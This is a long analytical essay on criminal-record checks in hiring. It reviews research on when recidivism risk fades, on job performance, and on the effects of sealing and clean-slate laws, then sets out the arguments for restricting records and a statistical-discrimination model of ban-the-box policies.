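Most people with a conviction have never been in prison, and their risk of arrest can fall to an ordinary level fairly quickly. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Blumstein and Nakamura used the records of about 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980. They calculated how long someone had to go without another arrest before their risk was no higher than that of the general population at the same age. For people first arrested at 18, it took 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 years after an aggravated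 assault and 3.8 years after a burglary. The wait would be longer in a comparison with people who have no record, because the general population includes people who do.

Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway made the stricter comparison in *Enduring Risk?* (2007), using police records of people born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1942. After about seven years without an offense, people with an old record were almost indistinguishable in their risk of offending from people with none. Both studies cover people who grew up decades ago, when police made different arrests and fewer employers ran checks, so the exact number of years may not apply today.

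*The Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) followed people convicted in the Netherlands. After about ten years, young people with a first conviction had a similar risk of a new conviction to people without a record, and older people reached that point sooner. People with many convictions took more than 20 years or never reached it. A single limit of seven years is therefore probably too long for someone with one conviction in middle age and too short for someone with a dozen.

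### How people with records do at work

New arrests and bad work are different outcomes. An employee arrested for a bar fight may still be reliable at work, and one who steals from the till may never be arrested. Two studies have looked at what people with records do once they are hired.

The US military normally rejects people with felony-level records but grants waivers to some after reviewing their whole history. In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (2018), Lundquist, Pager and Strader compared these recruits with others who enlisted between 2002 and 2009, a total of about 1.3 million people. Those with felony-level records left because of poor performance at the same rate as recruits with no record. They were also promoted faster and reached higher ranks.

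In *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018) studied a more ordinary workforce of customer service and sales employees, mostly in call centers. Employees with records were no more likely than others to lose their jobs involuntarily and much less likely to quit, perhaps because they had fewer alternatives. Their lower quit rate is valuable to call centers, where turnover is expensive. They were slightly more likely to be fired for misconduct, but the researchers found this increase only in sales jobs, not in customer service.

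Neither study shows how a random applicant with a record would perform, because the employers had already chosen the ones they thought most promising. The military's review was especially thorough. If anything, the soldiers' results suggest that it was too strict and that some of the people it turned away would have done well. The studies support individualized assessment more than they support ignoring records. They also fit the third Green factor, since the same kind of record predicted misconduct in sales but not in customer service.

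### Two applicants

The woman with the theft conviction has applied to pack phones at the warehouse. A 40-year-old man has applied for the same job. Three years ago a court convicted him of a felony for injuring a cyclist while driving drunk. He left prison last year and has no other convictions.

| Green factor | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the offense | Theft, with a year on probation | Serious injury, with a prison sentence |
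| Time passed | Eight years since the conviction | Three years since the conviction, one since his release |
| Nature of the job | Closely related, since she would handle valuable goods | Barely related, since he would not drive |

The factors conflict for both of them. Her offense is the one a warehouse manager would worry about most, but it is old and fairly minor. After eight clean years, her risk of arrest is probably close to that of other people her age. Rejecting her would give a lot of weight to the word "theft" and almost none to everything since. His offense is much more serious, and one year out of prison is too short to show much. But the danger he posed came from his driving, and a packing-line job involves none. A careful manager could reasonably hire both.

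How much the manager has to assess depends on local law. In Philadelphia her conviction is too old to consider, whether it was a misdemeanor or a felony, so only his needs an assessment. In New York the manager would have to weigh both convictions under Article 23-A, and could probably defend a refusal more easily in her case, because theft has a direct relationship to handling phones. In a state with no use rule, the warehouse could refuse both applicants without assessing either conviction, and the main legal risk would be a disparate-impact lawsuit, which the EEOC is now unlikely to bring.

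The manager would have a much better reason to refuse the man if he had applied to drive a forklift instead, because he would be operating a heavy vehicle around other people a year after leaving prison for injuring someone with one. The manager might still ask whether he has stopped drinking, and offer him the packing job.

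## Rules that seal or erase the record

Rules that seal or erase a conviction keep it out of the background check, which avoids the difficulty of policing how an employer weighs it. But neither sealing nor expungement hides a record from everyone. Michigan's version, called a set-aside, limits public access to a conviction, but the police and some other agencies can still see it, according to Criminal Legal News.

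Most states exclude some people from record clearing. They may clear only misdemeanors or only nonviolent offenses, or set a maximum number of convictions. They also make people wait up to 20 years after the conviction or the end of the sentence.

### Few people apply

Under the older removal laws, people have to ask a court to clear their record. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, studied this process in Michigan. Their state data included the sealed records, which researchers can seldom get. Only 6.5% of people who qualified for a set-aside obtained one within five years. Each year, Michigan granted about 2,000 set-asides while its courts added about 300,000 convictions. The paperwork probably deters many people, and others may not know that they qualify or may doubt that a set-aside would help.

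Under automatic "clean slate" laws, the state searches its own files for records that qualify and seals them, so people don't have to apply. Prescott and Starr list Pennsylvania's 2018 law as the earliest, followed by laws in Utah, California and New Jersey in 2019 and Michigan in 2020. Pennsylvania seals charges that did not lead to a conviction without any waiting period, and some low-level convictions after ten years. The law has sealed nearly 40 million records belonging to more than 1.2 million people (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024, *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*). At first, the state excluded people who owed court fines and fees, but the legislature later dropped that condition.

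### New York's Clean Slate Act

New York's law goes further than Pennsylvania's because it covers most felonies. It took effect on November 16, 2024, and the courts have until November 16, 2027 to set up the process, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *New York State's Clean Slate Act*. The waiting period is three years for a misdemeanor and eight for a felony. Hinshaw's *The New York Clean Slate Act Goes Into Effect* (2024) explains that this period runs from sentencing or, for people who were locked up, from their release.

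To qualify, a person must get through the waiting period without a new conviction, finish any probation or parole, and have no charges pending. The Community Service Society of New York's *Clean Slate New York* adds that a person can have any number of convictions sealed. The law excludes sex crimes and the most serious class of felonies, except drug felonies. LawNY's *New York State Clean Slate Act* notes that it also excludes federal and out-of-state convictions.

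If the woman who applied to the warehouse had been convicted in New York, her theft conviction would now qualify for sealing whether it was a misdemeanor or a felony, because eight years have passed since her sentence. It might still appear on a background check until the courts seal it. The man who injured a cyclist left prison only last year, so he would have to wait about seven more years.

Besides sealing convictions, New York bars employers from asking about a sealed conviction or basing a decision on one, with limited exceptions, according to a summary on JD Supra. A manager who learns about the theft from an old news story therefore can't lawfully reject the woman because of it, although she would have trouble proving that was his reason.

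Some employers can still see sealed convictions. LawHelpNY lists schools, nursing homes, certain government agencies, and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Most of these exemptions protect children, patients or passengers.

### Spent convictions in Britain

Britain has had a general rule of this kind since the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974. After a set period, a conviction automatically becomes "spent", and the person may answer most employers as if it had never happened. The court's file still exists, but the basic background check leaves spent convictions out.

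New York's waiting period depends on the class of offense, while the period in England and Wales depends mainly on the sentence. Under rules in force there since October 2023, a conviction with a prison sentence of up to a year becomes spent one year after the sentence ends. The wait is four years for sentences of between one and four years, and seven years for longer ones, though some serious violent, sexual and terrorism offenses never become spent. A new conviction can extend the wait. As in New York, there are exemptions for sensitive work, such as jobs with children, where an employer can request a fuller check that may include spent convictions.

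A person leaving prison after a short sentence would wait much less time in England than the eight years New York requires after a felony. The British approach also uses the sentence to measure how serious the crime was, which avoids some of the problems with broad labels such as "felony".

### Copies that sealing doesn't reach

A court can seal its own file, but not the copies that screening companies already hold. A company can apply a seven-year limit from the date on its copy, but an old copy doesn't show whether the court has since sealed the original. To find out, the company has to check with the court again before it sends a report.

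Screening companies seem able to follow the simpler rule, a federal limit that for most jobs bars them from reporting charges that are more than seven years old and didn't lead to a conviction. Agan and colleagues obtained reports from one large screening company covering more than 11 million charges, and none included a charge that broke this limit. The data don't show how well the company kept up with sealing orders.

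News stories are harder to deal with because a sealing order doesn't require a newspaper to take down its report of an arrest. In an article for the Cato Institute, Prescott and Starr acknowledge the worry that sealing can't work because of the internet. Agan and colleagues doubt that online searches cancel out the benefits of sealing, because that would require most employers to search. Among the hiring professionals in their survey who knew how their firm ran criminal checks, only 9% said it did so in-house. But a manager can buy a formal report and also search for the applicant's name online, and the California survey by Oselin and colleagues suggests that many look applicants up early.

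### Evidence on jobs and earnings

Prescott and Starr found that within a year of a set-aside in Michigan, people's wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier trajectory would have predicted. This was mostly because people without work found jobs and people with very little work found steadier or better-paid ones. People who had obtained set-asides also had very low rates of later crime, which compared favorably with the general population's.

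Agan and colleagues studied people whose records were hidden without their asking, and the results were much less encouraging. They linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio, to federal tax data to see whether each person had any wages in a given year.

Their first test used the federal seven-year limit. They studied people who had been charged but never convicted, because a screening company's report on them should be blank seven years after the last charge. If the old charge was keeping them out of work, more of them should have had jobs after that. The second test used a Maryland law that extends the limit to convictions when the job is low-paid, and compared people there with people in places without such a law.

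The third test compared young people whose charges Pennsylvania had sealed with others whose charges stayed unsealed because they owed fines and fees. The table shows how the share of people with any wages changed. The first three rows give the change in the seventh year relative to the earlier trend. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| What disappeared from background checks | People studied | Change in share with any wages (percentage points) |
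|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor charges without conviction, after seven years | 159,194 | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) |
| Felony charges without conviction, after seven years | 40,540 | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.1) |
| Convictions in Maryland, after seven years | 110,227 | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Charges without conviction, sealed in Pennsylvania | 45,877 | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.1) |

All four estimates are close to zero, with ranges narrow enough to rule out a large average gain. The Pennsylvania result is the least certain because sealing continued into the first months of the pandemic. The Clean Slate Initiative, which helped pay for the research, points out in *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* that the Pennsylvania part of the study covers only charges without convictions. That is a fair limit, but the Maryland test covered convictions and also found no gain.

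Agan and colleagues cite a similar finding from New Zealand, which seals records automatically after seven years without a new conviction. Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum (2021) found no effect on employment there at the seven-year mark. Sealing records may still have other benefits, such as making it easier to rent a home.

### Why people who apply seem to gain more

People choose when to apply for a set-aside, and they may apply when their lives are already improving. Suppose a man who has been out of work for two years stops drinking, signs up for a training course, starts looking for a job and applies to clear his record, all in the same month. If he is working by the end of the year, the difference between his earnings before and after the set-aside will include any improvement that would have happened without it. Comparing his later earnings with their earlier trend doesn't solve this, because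 the trend changed when he decided to look for work.

Another possibility is that applicants really do benefit more. Someone may apply because a conviction is blocking a particular job, while many people whose records the state clears automatically aren't looking for work.

A study in San Joaquin County, California, helps separate these explanations. In 2014 California voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some theft and drug possession felonies into misdemeanors and let people have old convictions reduced. The county's public defender filed petitions for thousands of people without waiting for them to ask, largely in order of the first letter of their last names, so the timing had little to do with their circumstances. People who called the office had their petitions filed sooner, so *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) identifies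 likely applicants as those whose petitions came before their letter's turn.

Among the 655 likely applicants, the share with any wages was 3.7 percentage points higher in the year of the reduction than in the year before, a rise of about 12%. The share did not change significantly among the 4,967 people who probably hadn't applied.

The applicants' employment had started to rise the year before their reductions, so the reductions could not have caused that early rise. The same pattern appeared among applicants whose convictions were more than seven years old, even though California law already barred screening companies from reporting most convictions that old. Both results suggest that much of the apparent gain came from who applied and when they applied.

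The Michigan estimate of 22% is therefore probably too high. Part of the effect may still be real, since a set-aside hides the conviction, while a Proposition 47 reduction leaves a misdemeanor on the record. The low crime rate among Michigan's recipients also may not hold for everyone with a similar record, because people who apply may be unusually settled.

People whose records the county reduced without asking might also have failed to benefit because they didn't know about the change. To test this, the researchers and the public defender's office randomly chose 4,610 people to notify by phone, letter, email or text. Employment over the next two years was no higher among them than among people the office hadn't tried to notify. But the office could confirm reaching only about a quarter of the people chosen, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

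### Whether removal comes too late

Agan and colleagues estimate that average annual wages among people with a first felony conviction fell from about $9,400 two years before the conviction to $4,900 the year after, and had recovered only to $5,800 after five years. Even people whose first misdemeanor charge ended without a conviction earned less five years later. The record is not responsible for all of the fall after felony convictions, because prison explains some of it and addiction or illness may explain some of the rest.

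Employers become less concerned about a conviction as it ages. In a survey of hiring professionals by Agan and colleagues, 28% said they would probably or definitely hire a qualified applicant with a misdemeanor theft conviction from the past three years, and 82% said the same when the conviction was eight to ten years old. Respondents may be less willing to hire in practice than they say in a survey, but the pattern helps explain why hiding an old record changes so little.

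Agan and colleagues suggest that employment doesn't fully recover even as employers stop caring about a record, because the early rejections leave lasting gaps in people's work histories. After a first charge, people also shift toward temporary agencies and food service. Hjalmarsson, Lindquist and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Job Sorting and the Labor Market Effects of a Criminal Record* that a record moves people toward firms that are more willing to hire people with records, and lowers their monthly earnings. If the warehouse applicant spent her first three years after the theft conviction out of work, sealing it now would clear her background check but leave the three-year gap on her résumé.

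Gig work offers a way to test this explanation, because ride-hailing companies check records but hardly look at work history. In San Joaquin, having a felony reduced raised the share of people doing gig work by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 0.2%. Uber's policy was to accept drivers whose felonies Proposition 47 had reduced to misdemeanors. The increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it is what the explanation predicts. New York's exemption for Uber and Lyft may keep people whose records the state seals from getting this work.

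Clearing records sooner might prevent more of the damage. In San Joaquin, reductions seemed to raise employment when the conviction was less than four years old, though few people in the study had convictions that recent. The Pennsylvania study found no clear gain even for charges sealed after about 18 months, and neither study could test immediate sealing.

Earlier removal would also hide records while they still predict risk. In Bexar County, a recent charge or conviction strongly predicted another within five years, but six years after their last one, people were no more likely to offend than a random member of the population. A long waiting period therefore protects employers while the record is most informative, but that is also when a person with a record most needs a job.

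## Reasons for forbidding information that predicts

A recent conviction does tell an employer something about the risk of another, so a law that hides or discounts it needs a better defense than a law against asking about star signs. The defense has three premises:

1. An accurate prediction does not by itself entitle a decision maker to use the fact behind it.
2. There is a good reason not to use this particular fact.
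3. Restricting the fact serves that reason better than the alternatives would, without putting the cost on people who shouldn't have to pay it.

Few people dispute that accuracy alone doesn't justify using a trait in a decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote a book defending generalizations about people, and in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) he pointed out that most drivers accept insurance rates based on them. But *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026) quotes his view that a sound statistical link is "far from a sufficient condition" for using a trait. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in its 1978 pension ruling under Title VII.

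People disagree much more about whether there is a good reason to restrict criminal records, and about who ends up paying.

### Uneven policing and faulty files

A criminal record shows how police and courts responded to someone's conduct, so it can mislead when they respond differently to the same conduct. *Ban the Black Box*, a 2019 law review note, cites a National Research Council report on drug arrests. In the 1980s the drug arrest rate was six times as high for Black people as for white people, and more recently it has been three to four times as high. Surveys suggest that Black people commit no more drug crimes than white people do.

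Suppose a warehouse has 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and 20 in each group have used illegal drugs. Eight of the Black applicants and two of the white ones were convicted of it, and all ten records are accurate. If a manager rejects those ten people, 12 Black and 18 white drug users remain among the applicants. A clean record is weaker evidence that a white applicant hasn't used drugs, since 18% of the white applicants without a record have used them, compared with 13% of the Black ones.

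Uneven policing can also make criminal records look more predictive of reoffending than they are, because studies often measure reoffending by new arrests. If police patrol one neighborhood heavily, its residents will have more first arrests and more second arrests, even if they behave like everyone else.

The law professor Lior Strahilevitz opposes hiding records but accepts part of this. In *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (2008), he considers three arguments for making it harder to identify people with records and gives significant weight only to the claim that the justice system is corrupt. He is less worried about errors in the files, because he thinks those that are hard to remove mostly involve mistaken identity, which birth dates or fingerprints can fix. He is right that correcting a file is better than hiding it when it contains a stranger's conviction, but correction doesn't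 help when the file is accurate and the policing was uneven. The argument from uneven policing is much weaker for crimes such as robbery, which police usually learn about from victims, than for drug possession.

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, adds that acting on accurate information can compound an earlier injustice. She imagines Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers look for because the state underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for that reason judges her skills correctly but adds to the harm caused by the underfunding. Hellman counts this as a reason against rejecting Aliyah, though other reasons can outweigh it. Without that qualification, the principle would be unworkable because employers have to consider whether applicants can do the job.

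### Costs that fall on the public

Refusing people with records can make sense for each employer and still leave everyone worse off. If the warehouse turns away the woman with the theft conviction, it avoids a small risk and loses almost nothing, because other people want the job. But if every warehouse, shop and call center nearby does the same, she may have no lawful way to earn a living. Taxpayers then support her, or pay to imprison her if she steals again. A manager who hires her takes on the risk but receives almost none of the money this saves taxpayers.

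Granik and Kulow cite an estimate that poor job prospects for people with felony convictions or prison records cost the US economy $78 billion to $87 billion in 2014. Employers' refusal to hire them can't account for all of that loss, since addiction and poor schooling also keep people out of work.

This reason fits timing rules fairly well because, as *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle* observes, these rules target barriers that block every applicant with a record at the start. A criminal-record tick box on every application form in a city could do the public great harm, even though a single refusal does little.

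Strahilevitz objects that taxpayers as a whole, rather than employers, should pay for a benefit to the public. He would give employers tax credits for hiring people with records, or insure them against hires that go wrong. Zatz, in *Criminal Records Exclusion, Rational Discrimination, and Ban the Box*, notes that critics made the same argument against requiring employers to accommodate workers with disabilities. Congress imposed that cost on employers anyway, which is at least a precedent for making them bear the cost here.

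Subsidies also do little to influence a manager who throws away every form with a ticked box, because that manager never calculates whether a tax credit would cover the risk. A timing rule could make the credit more effective by letting the applicant reach an interview first.

### Punishment after the sentence

*Ban the Black Box* opens with the story of Beverly Harrison, who took a job as a crossing guard in 2013 after retiring from 28 years of work for the city of Dallas. Eight days later she lost the job because of an assault conviction from almost 40 years earlier, when she was 18. A court is supposed to set a punishment in proportion to the crime. Employers who refuse to hire someone decades later add to that punishment, and no judge decides when that extra punishment should end.

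One answer is that a refusal isn't a punishment. A bank that declines to lend to someone who went bankrupt is protecting its money, and serving a sentence doesn't make a person safe to hire. This is a good answer for employers who are responding to risk, but a poor one for those who would refuse people with records whatever the risk. There is some evidence that aversion to records goes beyond risk.

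Sugie, Zatz and Augustine (2020), in *Employer aversion to criminal records*, asked people involved in hiring to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to call back hypothetical applicants or offer them an interview. In some files the only sign of illegal drug use was on social media, while others included an arrest or a conviction. The average rating was 3.69 for applicants with no sign of drug use, 3.37 for drug use alone and 3.19 for a conviction. About a third of the penalty for a conviction therefore came from the record rather than the drug use.

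Respondents also expected people with convictions to be late more often and to use inappropriate language, neither of which has much to do with drugs. Zatz calls such results "the hallmarks of stigmatization, not rational risk management". That is probably too strong. The gap in hiring scores was small, and the experiment couldn't test whether the respondents' expectations were wrong, since a conviction might predict lateness. For manual jobs, a conviction made no clear difference beyond the drug use itself.

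If punishment should end with the sentence, the obvious remedy is a removal rule, because the state created the record and can withdraw it. Applied strictly, that principle would require sealing every record on the day the sentence ends, even that of a nurse who abused patients, which hardly anyone wants. Waiting periods and exemptions for sensitive jobs are a concession that risk can outlast punishment.

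### Judging people as individuals

People often object that a rule against hiring anyone with a record treats applicants as members of a category. Schauer replies that every judgment about a person depends on generalizations, even when it is based on individual testing. An airline could test every pilot's eyesight and drop the age limit of 65, but it would still be assuming that someone who sees well in a laboratory today will see well in a cockpit next month.

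Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* offers a version of the principle that survives this objection. He argues that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have shaped their own life. An employer fails to do this if it rejects an applicant over a criminal record "in spite of obvious evidence of his successful rehabilitation". For example, Harrison's employer could have considered 28 years of public service.

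Eidelson's account supports a use rule, specifically an individualized assessment. It doesn't support hiding records, because he holds that respect for individuals never requires anyone to leave out true and relevant facts. Stealing is also a choice, and a manager who doesn't know about the theft can't give the applicant credit for the eight years since. At most, the account supports a short delay in disclosing the conviction, so that it doesn't keep the manager from considering everything else about her.

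Assessing people individually takes time, and Schauer warns that "individuation requires individuators". A conditional-offer rule greatly reduces this work, because the manager has to assess only the person who got the offer rather than the several hundred who applied.

### The case for letting employers know

The most serious objection to restricting records concerns safety. A nursing home that unknowingly hires someone convicted of abusing patients endangers people who had no say in the decision. It doesn't help them that most people with records would have done the job well. An employer that knows about a conviction can also take precautions short of refusal, such as keeping a new employee with a theft conviction away from the cash for the first year.

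Employers also worry about lawsuits. Under the doctrine of negligent hiring, a customer injured by an employee can sue the employer for failing to anticipate the danger. Employers could reasonably complain if the state told them to disregard a conviction and a jury then held them liable for doing so. A legislature can resolve this conflict by protecting employers that follow the rules. Sugie and colleagues explain that workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees from suing their employer for negligence, even if a coworker assaults them. This limits the employer's liability, but coworkers can still get hurt. The managers in Sugie and colleagues' experiment penalized convictions in office jobs as well as in customer-facing jobs, so fear of lawsuits probably doesn't explain much of their aversion to applicants with convictions.

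Some people argue more generally that employers should be free to know about an applicant's convictions, because the employer bears the loss if a new hire steals and because a conviction, unlike a medical diagnosis, results from a public trial or plea. Strahilevitz quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who wanted the law to encourage employers to gather "as much individual information as possible" so that they would rely less on broad statistical judgments.

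Strahilevitz's main objection to hiding criminal records is that employers who can't see them may guess from race instead. Black men who have never broken the law would then lose jobs because of other people's crimes, so the laws would harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Experiments on callbacks can test whether employers really do this. Strahilevitz would rather have the government put all adult convictions online.

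Zatz replies that the employer is to blame for this discrimination, and that letting employers exclude people with records is the wrong way to fight it. OnLabor's *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part II* adds that the number of Black people employed is not the final measure of racial justice. These are fair points about fault, but legislators must also consider who will lose interviews. They can't rely on discrimination law to prevent the discrimination, since many victims never sue.

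Publishing records also has drawbacks, as Strahilevitz acknowledges. Some employers that don't currently screen for convictions would start. And the more a prejudiced manager knows about an applicant, the easier it is to find a respectable excuse for rejecting him.

Strahilevitz also makes an exception that weakens his case. He would keep HIV status private, even though this may lead employers to avoid gay men, because society has decided that employers shouldn't discriminate against people with HIV. In 2008 he could say that tolerating discrimination against people with criminal records had broad support. Many more states have restricted it since then. Most of their laws only delay when employers may ask about criminal records, so convictions still have far less protection than HIV status, but it is now harder to treat the matter as settled.

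The worry that a rule will shift harm to other applicants applies mainly to rules that hide the record. If the warehouse manager knows she will see a background check and can refuse someone who poses a real risk, she has less reason to guess from an applicant's race. A flat ban on using old convictions leaves more temptation to guess from race, because an employer who dislikes those convictions can't openly act on them.

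### Five cases

A man convicted three years ago of stealing from his employer's accounts applies to a bank for a job managing customers' savings. None of the four reasons helps him much. Embezzlement is usually discovered through audits, so uneven policing has little effect on who is caught, and an individualized assessment would probably go against him. *Ban the Black Box* notes that federal law bars insured banks from hiring people convicted of crimes of dishonesty, though Congress relaxed this for many older offenses in 2022. A timing rule would only waste his time and the bank's. But the public still benefits if he works somewhere, and his conviction has little bearing on driving a bus. A use rule can let the bank consider the conviction and forbid a bus company from doing so, whereas sealing the record would hide it from both.

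Suppose a woman who was convicted of drug possession 12 years ago, and has had no trouble since, applies for a warehouse job. All four reasons for forbidding the information apply to her. Police enforce drug laws unevenly, her sentence is long over, the public gains if she works, and her recent life is better evidence about her than the conviction is. This is the best case for a removal rule, because after so long the record also predicts little and the employer loses almost nothing by not having it. If the job involves a forklift and the manager is worried about drug use, a drug test would be more informative than the old conviction.

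The argument from distortion is strongest when a man has an arrest that never led to a charge, because the file shows only that an officer suspected him. He had no sentence to extend, so even a small penalty in hiring is hard to justify. For *The Edge of Stigma*, researchers sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs, with one man in each pair reporting a disorderly conduct arrest that hadn't led to a conviction. Employers called back the men who reported an arrest about 4 percentage points less often. The state should seal such arrests quickly, without a waiting period to prove rehabilitation, because no offense was proved.

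The hard case is a care worker arrested twice on suspicion of hitting residents. Some accusers can't testify, so the lack of a charge is less reassuring than usual. A narrow exemption could let care homes see these arrests but require them to look into the conduct and hear the applicant's side before deciding.

Two of the arguments for restricting criminal records don't apply to a genetic test showing that an applicant is likely to develop a serious illness, because the test may be perfectly accurate and there was no crime to punish. The argument about harm to the public still applies, since if employers could refuse people with high genetic risks, some healthy people would never find work and others would avoid tests that could help their doctors. Eidelson's principle supports a ban a little, because a gene isn't evidence of how someone has lived, but it wouldn't require an employer to ignore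 the gene.

Most people would probably give a simpler reason for forbidding the use of genetic information in hiring, which is that nobody chooses their genes. That reason is harder to apply to convictions. *Civil Disabilities in an Era of Diminished Privacy* (Elmore 2015) nonetheless uses genetic screening as a model for limiting criminal-record checks. The comparison works better for the social effects of exclusion than for responsibility. The best rule for genetic information permanently bans employers from asking for it, and also bans them from using it if they find out anyway. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 takes roughly this approach. Sealing genetic test results would be a mistake, because the patient's doctors need them.

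Suppose an employer sorts applicants by home postcode (ZIP code in the United States), and people from one postcode quit sooner on average, partly because its buses and schools are bad. If the data are accurate, better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman proposes that courts ask why a trait predicts an outcome, and presume against using the trait if past injustice is the likely reason. She is writing about government classifications by sex, but the same test would count against using a postcode whose residents do badly because of underfunded schools.

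The employer also learns very little about any one person from the postcode. If the shift starts at 6 a.m., the manager can ask each applicant whether they can get there by then. A removal rule makes no sense for an address, because the employer will need it for payroll. A timing rule suits it well, because employers seldom have a good reason to know where someone lives before deciding whether to hire them. A use rule would also be needed to stop the employer from withdrawing an offer over the address.

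## What a decision maker infers when a record is hidden

The economist Jennifer Doleac argues in the Batten School's *Jennifer Doleac on How “Ban the Box” Policies Hurt Black Applicants* that employers who can't see criminal records "aren't simply going to throw up their hands" and pick at random. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied how employers guess at what they can't see, mostly to explain why equally able workers fare differently. Their models help predict when hiding a record will lead employers to judge people by race, and who will lose from it.

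### Judging people by the group average

The theory of statistical discrimination began with papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) explains that economists often cite the two together, although they describe different sources of inequality. Phelps starts with groups that already differ, or that employers can't assess equally well, while Arrow shows how employers' expectations can make identical groups different.

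In Phelps's model, an employer wants to know a worker's skill but sees only an imperfect signal of it, such as a test score. The employer's best estimate combines the score with the average for the worker's group:

estimated skill = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of skill within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's errors. It is close to 1 for a very accurate test and close to 0 for a very poor one.

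Suppose two applicants both score 70, but the average skill is 60 in one applicant's group and 50 in the other's. If the test is good and the employer gives the score a weight w of 0.75, with the rest on the group average, the employer estimates their skill at 67.5 and 65. If the test is poor and w is 0.25, the estimates are 62.5 and 55. The gap triples because the employer knows less about each person.

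When the criminal record is taken off an application, the manager similarly relies more on the information that remains, including a name that suggests race. A statistical model trained on past decisions can do the same with its remaining data.

Phelps also considered groups with the same average skill when the test is less accurate for one of them. Employers give that group's scores less weight, which hurts its strong applicants and helps its weak ones but leaves its average pay unchanged. These effects no longer balance when jobs are scarce. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch (1996) in which employers get more information about applicants from the dominant group, so those applicants make up most of the candidates who look outstanding. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the dominant group fills every job approaches one.

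### Prejudice and mistaken beliefs

An employer that turns away Black applicants may also be prejudiced or misinformed. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) distinguishes these explanations from statistical discrimination based on correct beliefs. Prejudice leads to what economists call taste-based discrimination, in which an employer avoids a group even when it knows the applicants are equally good. A misinformed employer relies on an incorrect group average.

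A manager who can't see criminal records may reject a Black applicant because he guesses that the applicant has a conviction, or because he dislikes Black people. A single rejection looks the same in either case and is equally illegal, but showing the manager that the applicant has no convictions removes only the first reason.

According to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), competition weakens taste-based discrimination when some employers are less prejudiced than others. Economists know less about how to reduce statistical discrimination, apart from giving decision makers better information. Ban-the-box laws do the opposite by taking information away.

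*Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that when employers can learn more about each worker's skills, their misperceptions of the worker's group matter less. This tends to raise the average pay of groups that employers underrate and lower the average pay of groups they overrate. Hiding records should have the opposite effect, so ban-the-box laws may do the most harm where managers overestimate how many Black men have convictions.

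The explanations can overlap. A manager may know accurately which groups have more convictions but be unreasonably averse to people with convictions, as some respondents in Sugie and colleagues' experiment seemed to be. The manager's guess about an applicant would then be statistically sound, but the reason for guessing would be a prejudice.

### Why a delay is enough

Employers can still have a reason to guess who has a record under a ban-the-box law, even though the law only postpones the background check. Agan and Starr point out that the theory of statistical discrimination requires only that information take time or money to get, not that it be unavailable. If a manager will reject anyone with a conviction, interviewing someone who later fails the check wastes time, so the manager can save time by avoiding applicants who seem likely to fail it.

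Suppose the warehouse has many openings and each interview costs $30 of the manager's time. Interviewing someone without a record is worth V dollars on average, before subtracting the $30. Interviewing someone with a record is worth nothing, because this manager will never hire them. The applicants belong to two groups that differ only in the share with records, which is 6% in one and 25% in the other. These are the shares for non-Black and Black people in the early estimate that Agan and Starr cite.

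While the box is on the form, the manager interviews everyone without a record as long as V is more than $30. Once the box is gone, the manager knows only which group each applicant belongs to. If p is the share of that group with records, an interview is worth (1 − p)V on average, and the manager will hold it only if that is more than $30. So V must exceed about $31.91 for the group in which 6% have records, and $40 for the group in which 25% do.

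| Value of interviewing someone without a record (V) | Interviews per 100 applicants, records visible (6% group, 25% group) | Interviews per 100 applicants, records hidden (6% group, 25% group) |
|---|---|---|
| $31 | 94, 75 | 0, 0 |
| $36 | 94, 75 | 100, 0 |
| $45 | 94, 75 | 100, 100 |

When V is $36, an interview is worth $33.84 on average in the 6% group and $27 in the 25% group, so hiding records leads the manager to interview everyone in the first group and no one in the second. Six people with records in the first group gain an interview. In the second group, 75 people without records lose one, and the 25 people with records still don't get one.

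Above $40, the manager interviews everyone. Only people with records gain from this, and they gain only an interview, because the manager still rejects them after the check. Between $30 and about $32, the manager stops interviewing anyone when records are hidden.

The manager also has a financial reason to break the law. With 100 applicants from each group and V at $36, interviewing nets $1,014 when records are visible. When records are hidden, a manager who interviews only the 6% group nets $384. One who obeys Title VII and treats both groups alike would still interview everyone, but would net only $84. Enforcing the ban on racial discrimination would protect all 75 people without records in the 25% group, at a cost to the employer.

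### How the assumptions matter

The harshest assumption is that a person with a record is worth nothing to the employer. Suppose instead that V is still $36 but someone with a record is worth $15. A manager who can see the record won't spend $30 to interview that person. When the record is hidden, the average interview in the 25% group is worth $30.75 under this assumption, up from $27. That is more than the $30 cost, so the manager interviews everyone in both groups. By the time the check reveals a conviction, the manager has already spent the $30, and hiring the person is worth $15 more than turning them away.

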